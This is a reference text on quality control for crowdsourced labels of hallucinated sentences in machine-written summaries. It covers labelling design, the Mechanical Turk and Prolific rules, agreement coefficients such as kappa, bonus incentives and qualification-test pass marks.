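# Quality control for crowdsourced labels of hallucinated sentences in machine-written summaries

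## The labelling task, the workers and how agreement is measured

Programs that summarise text sometimes write hallucinated sentences, which contradict the source text or state something it does not support. To measure how often a program does this, researchers commonly ask people to compare each summary sentence with the source and mark the errors. Researchers also use these labels to evaluate software meant to detect such errors automatically. Much of the labelling goes to crowdworkers, people who sign up on a website to do small paid tasks. The person or team that posts a task and pays for it is called the requester.

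Published studies often don't describe the controls used to keep bad labels out of their data. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024, about half of them on summaries, and found that only 22 reported any quality assurance.

### What the worker does

Suppose a worker receives this invented news item:

> Aldmere's town council voted 6 to 3 on Tuesday to close the swimming pool on Mill Street. Repairs would have cost £2 million, according to the council's engineer. A new pool is due to open beside the railway station in 2028.

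Next to it stands a machine-written summary:

1. Aldmere's council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street pool.
2. A new pool is due to open on Mill Street in 2028.
3. Swimmers protested outside the town hall before the vote.

Sentence 1 is correct. Sentence 2 contradicts the source, in which the new pool is beside the railway station. Sentence 3 adds a protest that is not in the source. It counts as hallucinated even if the protest happened, because the worker judges the summary only against the source.

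Many later campaigns follow a design from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021). FRANK is a collection of 2,250 labelled summaries of news articles. Workers saw the article beside the summary, with the sentence they were judging highlighted in yellow. They first chose whether the sentence was factual and, if it was not, picked the type of error. In a pilot, the researchers had asked workers to rate the whole summary on a scale, but workers agreed less and the researchers could not tell from the ratings where the error was.

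FRANK has seven error types, plus "other". The table applies them to the Aldmere story. Its last column gives the shorter list of reasons that Malon and Zhu (2024) offered their workers in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*.

| FRANK type | Example | Nearest reason in Malon and Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The council refused to close the pool. | Contradicts article |
| Entity | The council voted to close the railway station. | Contradicts article |
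| Circumstance (time, place, manner) | A new pool is due to open on Mill Street. | Contradicts article |
| Coreference | "They voted to close the pool", with nobody named before | Pronoun reference |
| Discourse link (order or cause) | The council voted after the new pool had opened. | None of its own |
| Out of article | Swimmers protested before the vote. | Adds unsupported information |
| Grammatical | The pool voted have already closing. | Meaningless |

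Malon and Zhu shortened the list because FRANK's workers had agreed poorly on the fine-grained error types. The workers' labels for whether a sentence was factual matched the majority label for that sentence 91% of the time. Where all three workers had found an error, only 73.9% of the labels for its type matched the majority.

### The platforms

Malon and Zhu paid a piece rate of $1.20 per finished summary, so workers earned the same amount however long a summary took. They estimated that each summary would take four minutes, which comes to $18 an hour. Three workers labelled each summary, so its labels cost $3.60 before any platform fees.

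Both campaigns ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, for two decades the best-known marketplace for such work. According to its *FAQs*, a requester posted tasks, a worker accepted one and submitted an answer, and the requester had 30 days to approve or reject it. Approval released the payment, and the requester could add a bonus for good work. Amazon took no part in approving or rejecting answers, and a worker who objected to a rejection could only write to the requester.

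Requesters first filtered workers by their approval rate on earlier tasks. Malon and Zhu required a rate of 90% and at least 1,000 approved tasks. This filter is loose, since a worker with 1,000 approvals could have about 111 rejections and still pass. The platform also approved work automatically when the requester did nothing, so the approval rate measures how rarely requesters rejected a worker's tasks, which can differ considerably from how often the worker was right.

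Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, and Amazon gave requesters until October 30 to settle approvals and bonuses (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). Amazon cited only "an assessment" of its services as the reason, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Kauffman, who had worked on the site full-time, recalls in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that it once had more than 500,000 registered workers and that the work typically paid too little.

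Answers on Mechanical Turk had been poor for some time. Kay (2025) gave workers on Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Connect 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should tend to disagree with the other, so answers to each pair should be negatively correlated. Most pairs were on Prolific and Connect, but over 96% were positively correlated on Mechanical Turk. Restricting the sample to workers with high reputations did not fix this, and neither did common attention checks.

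Nearly all the published experience with labelling summaries that this reference draws on comes from a marketplace that has shut, so a requester starting now has to apply it on a site with different rules. Prolific is the obvious candidate, and its base reward is also a piece rate. As of late 2026, Prolific requires at least £6 or $8 an hour, based on the expected duration, and recommends £9 or $12. Bonuses do not count towards the minimum. Prolific automatically approves and pays for any submission that nobody reviews within 21 days.

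Prolific differs most from the old marketplace in how much it restricts rejection. A requester may refuse to pay for failed attention checks or exceptionally fast work, but only under set conditions. Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?* sets a default limit on rejections per study and rules out rejecting in bulk. A rejection also lowers the participant's score on the site, and too many lead to removal. These limits protect honest workers from careless requesters, but a requester who expects many bad labels cannot rely on refusing payment and does better to keep careless workers out beforehand. Many requesters seem not to use even the power they have. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found that workers who used a chatbot were virtually always paid, even where the instructions forbade it. Prolific's *Methodological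 justification pack* describes an automatic flag for exceptionally fast submissions but still advises researchers to add their own checks.

### Why labels go wrong

A worker can give a sentence the wrong label because they were careless, because they misunderstood the instructions, or because careful readers disagree about the sentence. These causes look alike in the data but need different remedies.

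A careless worker marks sentence 2 of the Aldmere summary as correct because she did not check where the new pool will be built. The open round of Malon and Zhu's campaign admitted anyone who had passed the entry test, and most of its workers were careless.

A worker who misunderstands the instructions may read every word of the article and summary and still apply the wrong rule. Malon and Zhu told their workers that new information is an error even if it is true. If the article mentions only "Spokesman Jones" and the summary calls him "Bob Jones", the first name is unsupported, but a worker who happens to know his name could easily leave it unmarked. They also told workers to label a stray "Sure!" at the start of a summary as meaningless. Workers would not guess that rule from the article. Llama 2, one of the two models tested, opened most of its summaries that way, so a worker who missed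 this instruction would repeat the mistake many times. Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, list the clarity of the task description among the factors that affect the quality of crowd work. Worked examples would help, but Schmidtová and colleagues found them in the guidelines of only six evaluations.

Some careful readers will call the sentence "The council thought the repairs too expensive" a fair inference and others will call it unsupported, because the Aldmere story gives the price and the decision but not the reason. Pagnoni and colleagues found a similar problem in sentences where two workers chose one error type and the third chose something else. Workers often confused a wrong relation with information from outside the article, which the researchers attributed to real differences over what a reader can verify from the text.

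One of their findings doesn't fit neatly under any of the three causes. When two workers had marked a pronoun that referred to nobody in the summary, the dissenting third worker chose "no error" in 69.7% of cases. The instructions described exactly this situation, but readers who have just finished the article seem to supply the missing name without noticing, even when told not to.

Screening can catch carelessness if it continues after admission, since a worker can concentrate during a test and rush afterwards. It catches only some misunderstandings, because a test exposes a misread rule only if one of its questions depends on that rule. Teaching is often the better remedy. Pagnoni and colleagues put every newcomer through a tutorial that gave feedback on wrong answers and did not count towards admission. Screening cannot settle sentences on which careful readers differ. If a requester removes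 workers for dissenting on those sentences, the labels will agree more but be no more correct. A sharper rule helps in these cases, as do coarser categories of the kind Malon and Zhu chose.

Giving each sentence to several workers and taking the majority label helps correct scattered mistakes. If three workers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). But careless workers do not err independently. Two who always click "no error" will outvote a careful third on every hallucinated sentence. Workers who misunderstand a rule in the same way will also outvote one who applies it correctly.

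### Measuring agreement

Requesters rarely know the true label, so they check how often workers agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of sentences to which two workers give the same label. But workers can agree by chance, and they often do when one label is much more common than the other.

Cohen's kappa, a measure for two labellers, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

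Here pₒ is the observed raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement one would expect if each worker handed out labels at random, in the proportions he or she actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Take two workers, Ann and Ben, who have labelled the same 100 sentences:

| | Ben: error | Ben: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: error | 15 | 5 | 20 |
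| Ann: no error | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 70 = 85 sentences, so pₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would say "error" on 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the sentences and "no error" on 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so pₑ is 0.65. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57.

The correction matters most for a worker who does no work and answers "no error" every time. Suppose 95 of 100 sentences are correct and 5 are hallucinated. The worker finds none of the five errors but still matches the true labels on 95 sentences, a raw accuracy of 95%. Chance agreement is also 1.00 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.

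*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary on harms from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 for sets of items on which one of two annotators always chose the dominant answer. The researchers treated the zero as an artefact of lopsided data and also reported Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that assumes much less chance agreement when one label dominates. Their annotators may well have been careful, but AC1 would be a poor choice for catching idle crowdworkers because it gives the worker who always answers "no error" a score of about 0.95.

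The complaint about lopsided data still has some merit. Suppose two careful workers disagree on 4 sentences out of 100. If each marks half the sentences as errors, kappa is 0.92. If each marks only five, the same number of disagreements gives a kappa of 0.58. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a common convention that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. By that convention, agreement is strong in the first case but falls short of acceptable in the second. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these measures, advises interpreting them in relation to the task and data, not as absolute measures of quality. A kappa from a set with few hallucinated sentences is hard to compare with one from a set with many.

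Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more workers per sentence. It starts with the share of worker pairs that agree on each sentence. With three workers, that share is three out of three if all the labels match and one out of three if they split two to one. It then averages the shares over all sentences and corrects for chance with the same formula, using the proportions of labels pooled from all workers.

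Pagnoni and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual, over 4,942 sentences. In the same data, 91% of labels matched the majority, which sounds much better for two reasons. With three labels per sentence, 9% dissenting labels means that about 27% of sentences had a dissenter. The share of matching labels also cannot fall below 67%, because at least two of three workers always agree on a yes-or-no question, and it would average 75% if workers answered at random.

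Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It allows any number of workers. *Ebisu* (2026), a benchmark built on Japanese financial texts, notes that alpha also handles missing labels. This is useful when a requester discards a bad worker's labels, leaving some sentences with two labels instead of three.

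None of these coefficients measures whether labels are correct, since three workers who misread a rule in the same way agree perfectly. To measure correctness, a requester needs to compare the workers' labels with expert labels. Schmidtová and colleagues found no agreement figure in 27 of their 64 evaluations, and only two of the rest reported low agreement. They suspect that some researchers left out poor figures.

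## Why careless work pays, and what bonuses change

Most workers in Malon and Zhu's open round were careless, even though they were paid well and had all passed a test. Malon and Zhu had set that round aside as a trial, so they found this out before it could spoil their results.

### A campaign in order

Malon and Zhu wanted to compare four ways of generating summaries with a language model, using 50 news articles. Applicants first had to say whether each of seven single sentences from FRANK contained an error, and get at least six right. FRANK's own workers had labelled all seven unanimously.

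Everyone who passed could join the open round. It used 25 other articles, so careless labels there could not affect the final comparison. The researchers added one alertness check for every four summaries to test whether the worker was reading. Each check was an old FRANK summary containing one sentence with a unanimous label, and the worker passed by giving that sentence the same label.

The researchers then judged each worker by the share of checks passed, speed, and how often the worker's labels differed from the majority label. Those who did well received an exclusive qualification that let them work on the later batches. Most workers did not do well enough to receive it, and Malon and Zhu describe them as "aiming to collect rewards as fast as possible". A few workers who had proved reliable in the researchers' earlier projects also received the qualification, provided they passed the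 seven-question test.

Agreement with the majority is an unreliable test in such a round, because careless workers can easily outvote a careful one. The alertness checks don't have this problem, because their answers came from FRANK.

The labels used came from closed rounds, which admitted only workers with the exclusive qualification. Malon and Zhu kept applying their criteria to every batch. One worker who had met the criteria in the open round later began submitting highly inaccurate labels much too quickly. Malon and Zhu withdrew his qualification and discarded his labels, which left some summaries with two labels instead of three.

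### The arithmetic of rushing

Suppose a requester pays $1 per summary. A worker who spends five minutes on each earns $12 an hour, and one who clicks through each in thirty seconds earns $120 an hour.

If one item in five is an alertness check, as in Malon and Zhu's open round, and a careless worker fails half the checks, as she would by guessing, each item has a 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10 chance of exposing her. On average, she first fails a check after ten items, when she has worked for five minutes and earned $10. About one careless worker in eight would get through 20 items without failing a check (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

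If the requester pays for those ten items and then removes her, she loses her future work on the project. That loss is smaller than the pay for that work, because she can spend the time on other tasks. Suppose other tasks pay her $8 an hour. She could earn 67 cents elsewhere in the five minutes a careful summary takes, so labeling the summary gains her only 33 cents. Her ten rushed items gained her $9.33 more than five minutes of other work. She would have to label 28 summaries carefully to gain as much, which takes two hours and twenty minutes. If the requester has fewer than 28 left for her, she does better by rushing and being removed.

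In general, removal deters a worker who thinks only of money when

N × (p − w × c) > K × (p − w × r)

N is the number of summaries the worker could still label carefully, K is the number she can rush through before she is removed, p is the piece rate, and w is what she earns per minute elsewhere. A summary takes her c minutes with care and r minutes without. The table keeps c at five minutes and r at thirty seconds and varies the other values.

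| Piece rate | Pay elsewhere, per hour | Failed checks before removal | Careful summaries needed to match the gain from rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $8 | 1 | 28 |
| $1 | $10 | 1 | 55 |
| $1 | $8 | 3 | 84 |
| $2 | $8 | 1 | about 15 |

Doubling the piece rate doubles what a careless worker earns before she is caught, but it raises the value of staying even more. If other work pays $12 an hour or more, a $1 piece rate gives her no reason to stay, so the threat of removal doesn't deter her. The threat doesn't work in a small one-off job either, because she has little future work to lose. It is much stronger when the requester has thousands of summaries to label.

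A bonus makes part of the pay depend on the answers. Suppose a batch of 20 summaries includes four checks, and the $20 payment is split into $10 of base pay and a $10 bonus for getting at least three checks right. A worker who guesses has a 5 in 16 chance of getting the bonus, so she earns $13.13 on average for ten minutes of work. A careful worker earns $20 for 100 minutes. She makes $6.87 more than the guesser but works an hour and a half longer, so the extra time earns her about $4.60 an hour, which is still less than the $8 she could earn elsewhere. The bonus would have to be about $17.50 of the $20 for the extra time to earn $8 an hour.

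Few sites or workers would accept that. Prolific's minimum of $8 an hour excludes bonuses, so even the equal split would break its rules, since $10 of base pay for 100 minutes' work is only $6 an hour. For a worker who thinks only of money, a bonus of acceptable size therefore cannot outweigh the gain from rushing. It may still influence the many workers who are less calculating, but experiments are needed to find out.

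### FRANK's bonuses

Pagnoni and colleagues paid FRANK's workers 50% more than the average American minimum wage. They added a bonus for scoring at least 60% on the checks that ran throughout the work, and another for completing a set of ten annotations. They blocked workers who did badly on the checks, and the share they blocked was 30% without bonuses and under 10% with them.

The difference is large, but the researchers do not describe assigning workers to the two conditions at random. Workers with and without bonuses may have joined at different times or labelled different articles, and the offer of a bonus may have attracted more careful people. Even if the bonuses caused the whole difference, one rewarded accuracy, the other rewarded persistence, and both raised total pay, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. The comparison also uses the number of blocked users as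 its measure, and a worker can avoid being blocked while still mislabelling many sentences.

### Higher pay and pay tied to performance

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) separated the amount of pay from the conditions attached to it. They offered 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 spelling errors they had inserted. They randomly assigned workers to different bonus conditions. Some were told nothing about a bonus, some received an extra $1 regardless of performance, and some could earn the extra $1 by finding 75% of the errors that other workers found.

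Workers with the conditional bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than those without a bonus, as did workers with the unconditional dollar. Both differences were only just statistically significant, though a second round with new workers gave a similar result for the conditional bonus. The conditional scheme cost about $0.97 per worker, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional one.

Another part of the experiment suggests that the unconditional dollar improved work partly because workers feared losing their pay. The researchers told half the workers in each group that they would be paid if they found just one error. This guarantee lowered the number of errors found by 1.5 among workers without a bonus and by 1.3 among those with the unconditional dollar. It made no significant difference where the bonus depended on performance. Ho and colleagues infer that workers ordinarily fear rejection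 and so treat all pay as partly conditional. A higher rate then gives them more to lose, as in the table above. Higher pay alone would probably improve work less on a site that restricts rejection.

Many other studies have found that the amount of pay makes little difference to quality. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, a review, lists several in which financial incentives did not increase accuracy. In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021) offered 359 workers between $1 and $10 in total for answering the same long questionnaire twice, some weeks apart. Pay had no substantial effect on performance, measured partly by attention checks and the consistency of answers. It had a large effect on how many workers returned for the second questionnaire, from 18% of the worst-paid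 group to 70% of the best-paid. The researchers posted the pay conditions one after another over four months, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Ho and colleagues attribute the earlier null results to the tasks. Some were so easy that workers did well even for low pay, and in others the instructions may have made clear what was expected. For a requester who labels summaries in several rounds, whether workers return may matter more than any direct effect on accuracy, because poor pay would drive away the careful workers that the open round was meant to find.

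### How large a bonus, and for what

Larger bonuses help more, up to a point. In the proofreading task, a five-cent bonus did almost nothing. Across the amounts tested, up to $1, each extra dollar of bonus went with 1.4 more errors found, but the gains shrank as the bonus grew. Ho and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier experiment by Shaw and colleagues found little benefit from bonuses: it offered only three cents on top of a thirty-cent payment. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to designing such payments, likewise warns that large bonuses alone may not improve the work.

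Workers did about as well when the bonus required finding 25% of the errors others found as when it required 75%. Requiring 100% brought no significant improvement over offering no bonus, perhaps because some workers thought it was out of reach and gave up. A fixed target of five errors was in practice the same as the 25% requirement, since the article contained 20 errors, but workers given the percentage found 1.9 more. Those workers did not know the total and may have believed they needed to find more than five.

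That result bears on a theoretical worry raised in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025). The paper models a worker who receives a base wage plus a bonus for passing hidden check items, and who chooses her effort to maximise her pay minus the cost of that effort. If her effort were fixed above the pass mark, adding checks would quickly make her almost certain to pass. But a strategic worker responds to that safety by easing off. More checks let her keep her effort closer to the pass mark, where chance still decides some of the verdicts. As a result, the variance of the verdict falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks, rather than exponentially.

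In this model, workers produce roughly the quality needed to pass. A worker who knew that 60% earned FRANK's bonus would have had little financial reason to aim for 90%. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders followed the model less closely, since those with the 25% pass mark achieved more than a quarter of what the others did. But each proofreader did only one short task, and someone who labels hundreds of summaries has more opportunity to learn how little work is enough to earn the bonus.

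Bonuses also fail on tasks where trying harder doesn't help. In two further tasks, Ho and colleagues had workers transcribe handwriting and short audio clips of heavily accented speech. Bonuses made no significant difference to overall accuracy in either. For handwriting, this may be because workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right. For audio they got only 75.4%, so there was room to improve, but workers who spent longer did no better. In proofreading, however, workers found 0.42 more errors for each additional minute they spent. The researchers recommend running a small pilot at fixed pay, to see whether slower workers produce better answers, before offering bonuses.

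Unclear instructions can also make extra effort useless. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 Prolific workers label 100 photographs of building entrances as wheelchair-accessible or not, and randomly varied the instructions and the pay. Some workers could earn an extra £3 if eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right. Accuracy was 80.1% with this bonus and 78.2% without it. It was 85.6% with detailed rules, which specified for example that a ramp needs a handrail, and 74.9% with a one-sentence standard. The bonus made a significant difference only among workers who had the detailed rules. Workers offered the bonus spent 27% longer on each image, so they do seem to have tried harder, but extra care is of limited use to workers who don't know what counts as accessible.

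More effort would probably help workers catch most hallucinated sentences. A worker who rereads the Aldmere story, for example, will find out where the new pool will be. Effort would help less with a subtle inference, or with the orphaned pronouns that FRANK's workers overlooked despite explicit instructions. Ho and colleagues paid proofreaders a bonus based on the number of errors they found, but a summary labeller paid that way could mark every doubtful sentence as an error. The checks used to decide a labeller's bonus therefore need to include correct sentences as well.

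### Bonuses compared with the threat of removal

Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tested several forms of payment on Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs. They scored the boxes from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the true positions, and counted a missed face as zero. Nearly flat pay, with one rate for photographs of up to seven faces and a higher one for the rest, gave 73.7. Pay proportional to the number of faces gave 69.1. A small base payment with a promised bonus for each further correct box gave only 59.5, although a careful worker would have earned about the same per face. They suspect that workers were unwilling to do extra work for money that a requester might not pay. This is a serious objection to moving most of the pay into a bonus, which the arithmetic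 above would require.

Some versions of the task also included check items that showed workers their mistakes. Some workers could earn a bonus for a good record on these items, while others were warned that a poor record would exclude them from future tasks. The scores were 74.7 with the bonus and 75.5 with the warning, not a significant difference. The best score, 79.3, came from a version that combined graded bonuses with blocking. That version also displayed a running score and gave extra checks to workers who failed one, so the improvement cannot be credited to the payments alone. A warning costs nothing, and it may work as well as a bonus for a requester with plenty of future work to offer.

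### Why honest workers rush

The arithmetic above assumes a worker who cheats, but ordinary workers also have reasons to hurry. Fowler, Jiao and Pitts (2022), in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, asked 1,369 workers how academic surveys could be made less frustrating. Low pay accounted for 12% of the points they raised. Some said they had to fit many badly paid tasks into an hour to earn a decent wage. One wrote of fellow workers, "If the hit [task] is underpaid, they will probably rush through". Others complained that tasks expired before they could finish.

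Workers spend much of their time unpaid, searching for tasks or working on ones they later abandon. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) found that the average worker abandoned 26.5% of accepted tasks without pay and spent 17.2 hours on them. The median was under one hour, so a few workers account for most of that time. Fowler and colleagues report that the same analysis found only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25 an hour. Workers who earn so little have to make up for the unpaid time on paid tasks.

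Workers also fear rejection, which lowers their approval rate as well as their pay. In *Tactical Patterns for Grassroots Urban Repair* (2020), one participant said that Mechanical Turk was their only income and that they could not afford a rejection. It is less clear whether this fear makes people rush. In the proofreading experiment, it seems to have made them more thorough. But some of Fowler and colleagues' respondents said that complicated attention checks made them anxious and distracted them from the questions, and workers who are watching for these checks may read the ordinary items less closely.

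*Are We The Baddies?* argues that researchers who complain about bad data may be getting the data they deserve, and that adequate pay would show participants that their answers matter. In Malon and Zhu's open round, however, most workers were careless even though they were offered well above the minimum wage and told that their labels would go into published papers and datasets. *Creation of Reliable Relevance Judgments in Information Retrieval Systems Evaluation Experimentation*, a review of similar labelling work, reports that higher pay attracts better-qualified workers but sometimes also dishonest ones, and so requires strong quality control.

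An honest worker can also be fast. One of Fowler and colleagues' respondents described finishing a survey in two minutes when the requester had said it would take ten to fifteen, and then worrying that the work would be rejected for being done too quickly. Malon and Zhu based their pay on an estimated time per summary and treated excessive speed as a sign of carelessness. A requester who does the same needs to time some careful workers first, because a poor estimate would underpay slow workers or make fast ones look careless.

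## Qualification tests before the work starts

Bonuses and the threat of removal don't reliably stop workers from rushing, so requesters also try to screen out careless workers before the work starts. They usually filter applicants by country and past record, then give the rest a short test.

### Filters on country and past work

Besides the approval filters described earlier, Malon and Zhu required workers to be in the United States, Great Britain or Australia. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a collection of labelled summaries from nine subject areas, accepted workers from five English-speaking countries and required an approval rate above 95%. *DELUCIONQA* (Sadat, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), in which workers checked a chatbot's answers about a car manual, required 10,000 approved tasks and "Master" status, a badge Amazon gave to workers it rated highly.

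A country filter selects only roughly for fluent English and barely at all for careful work. Filters based on self-reported information are even weaker. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), surveyed workers reported that they often lied on demographic questions. They also considered the Master badge biased and largely ineffective.

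Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, tested how well a worker's record predicts quality. For each of two tasks, he recruited 15 groups of about 15 workers, divided by approval rate and number of approved tasks. One task was to find every mention of two people or things in a document. Fewer than a quarter of the workers with approval rates below 99% did it well, however many tasks they had completed. Above 99%, groups with more approved tasks did better. The other task was to rate the sentiment of short texts. Workers below 99% again did worse, but experience did not consistently help. The groups were so small that one worker could change a group's result by about seven percentage points, so only the larger differences are informative.

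On this evidence, a 90% approval-rate filter is far too low to separate good workers from bad. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) compared cut-offs of 80%, 90% and 95% and found that quality still varied widely. But a 99% filter is harsh on honest workers, since someone with 1,000 approvals would fail it after 11 rejections, even if the rejections were unfair.

Requiring many approved tasks also takes up a lot of workers' time. In a handful of Reddit threads that Kummerfeld collected, the median time to reach 5,000 approved tasks was 2.25 months, or almost 200 hours at 20 hours a week. Much of that work paid badly because better-paying requesters required a record of approved tasks first. At the site's median wage of $2.54 an hour, a worker would earn over $900 less in those hours than at the federal minimum wage. The estimate is rough because individual reports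 ranged from a month to a year. At the same pace, the 1,000 tasks that Malon and Zhu required would take about 39 hours. Kummerfeld found that requesters could lower the requirement to 2,500 without much loss of quality. He recommends using a short trial task with few or no entry requirements instead.

*Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (2020) supports selecting workers by test rather than by badge. Workers who had passed a test were more accurate than unscreened workers on both tasks studied, even when they had been tested on the other task. Workers with the Masters badge did well on one task but were the least accurate group on the other.

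### Building a test

The requester needs test sentences whose labels nobody disputes. Liu and colleagues, who modelled bonuses for passing hidden checks, point out that a question with an uncertain answer cannot distinguish a thoughtful worker from one who answers at random. Malon and Zhu therefore used sentences with unanimous labels. For a different task, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used four examples on which earlier annotators had strongly agreed.

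Liu and colleagues also recommend questions that resemble the real work, but this is hard to do using only sentences with undisputed labels. Annotators disagreed on about 27% of FRANK's sentences, and a test built from unanimous sentences leaves all of these out. Applicants will therefore tend to score higher on the test than on the work itself.

The test also needs enough correct and hallucinated sentences to fail people who give the same answer throughout. If the pass mark allows one mistake in seven and only one sentence is hallucinated, anyone who clicks "no error" seven times will pass. Including at least two sentences of each kind would prevent this, whichever answer the person repeats. One of the tests in *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, used five sound questions and five flawed ones, so anyone who gave the same answer every time would score only five out of ten.

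Pagnoni and colleagues included every error type in FRANK's test and required applicants to recognise them. But a pass mark of 85% allows at least one mistake in a test of seven or more sentences, so an applicant who never notices orphaned pronouns could pass if only one sentence contained that error. A requester who cares about a particular rule can set a separate minimum for it. *QuALITY* (2021), a reading-comprehension dataset, similarly required applicants to answer six of seven or seven of eight clear questions correctly and to spot at least one deliberately ambiguous question.

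Before the test, newcomers to FRANK took a tutorial with feedback, which used hand-written summaries containing every type of error. Keeping such a tutorial separate from the test lets applicants misread a rule once without being rejected, and it avoids revealing the test's answers. It also addresses much of the objection in *POQue* (2022), which used no test because an early misunderstanding could exclude a capable worker who would improve with feedback. *POQue* instead gave feedback during the work and kept workers who improved.

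Training of this kind may be uncommon. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from research papers. The papers reported training for only 18.7% of the tasks, though some researchers probably trained their annotators without mentioning it.

Applicants should get only one attempt at a short test in which each question has two possible answers. Mechanical Turk allowed one attempt unless the requester enabled retries, according to Amazon Web Services. Someone who guesses at random has a 6.25% chance of getting at least six of seven questions right, and about an 18% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. If applicants also see their score after each attempt, they can work out the answers by changing one at a time.

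Letting applicants retake a qualification test does less harm when they have almost no chance of passing by guessing. *Markerless Motion Capture in the Crowd* (2012) let applicants check their score as often as they liked, but the test compared 270 data points with an expert's.

### Pass marks compared

Malon and Zhu required six correct answers out of seven, and Pagnoni and colleagues required at least 85%. Lee and colleagues required a perfect score on ten questions that imitated the labelling tasks. Sadat and colleagues also required a perfect score, but on only three sentences, each of which could be supported by the source, contradicted by it, or neither.

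If an applicant gets each question right with probability p, independently of the others, her chance of getting at least six of seven right is

7 × p⁶ × (1 − p) + p⁷

The first term covers exactly six correct answers and the second covers all seven. For someone who flips a coin, p is 0.5 and the result is 8/128, or 6.25%. The table applies the same reasoning to other tests, assuming random guesses between two answers, or among three answers in the three-sentence test. The 17-of-20 row applies an 85% pass mark to a test of 20 questions.

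| Pass mark | Guesser passes | 80% accurate | 90% accurate | 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3, three possible answers | 3.7% | 51% | 73% | 86% |
| 6 of 7 | 6.25% | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 68% | 93% | 99% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| 17 of 20 | 0.1% | 41% | 87% | 98% |

Requiring ten correct answers out of ten keeps out almost every guesser, but it also rejects 65% of workers who are 90% accurate. A 20-question test with a pass mark of 17 keeps out guessers just as well and admits 87% of those workers. Lengthening the test therefore works better than requiring a perfect score on a short one. No test in the table does well at separating workers who are 80% accurate from those who are 90% accurate, which would take many more questions.

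Some requesters mark tests by hand. To build the PHD benchmark in *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, Yang, Sun and Wan (2023) needed workers to check 300 encyclopaedia-style articles written by ChatGPT. Workers had to search Wikipedia, and sometimes the wider web, for evidence about each claim. Applicants needed a university degree and an English-language certificate, and they read a guide before taking the test. Three of the ten candidates passed. These three later agreed closely with the researchers (average Cohen's kappa 0.85) on articles the researchers had labelled themselves. It is unknown how closely the seven who failed would have agreed. With only ten candidates, the long-run pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

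Pass rates in larger campaigns vary widely. In QuALITY, 45 of 148 applicants passed, and in *EgoNormia* (2025), on social norms, 33% of 350 did. *SafeTutors* admitted 24 of its 33 crowdworkers. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022), a recruitment study for summary evaluation, passed 26 of 200 on its first test. A low rate can result from hard questions or from careless applicants, so these rates do not show which test was strictest.

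Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, admitted 167 of 787 applicants on Prolific. Applicants rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and their ratings had to correlate with experts' ratings at 0.65 or more on each. Correlation ignores a constant difference, so an applicant who rated every summary one point too high could still pass. This is tolerable for ranking summaries, but a requester who wants to count hallucinated sentences needs the labels themselves to be correct.

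### How the mix of applicants matters

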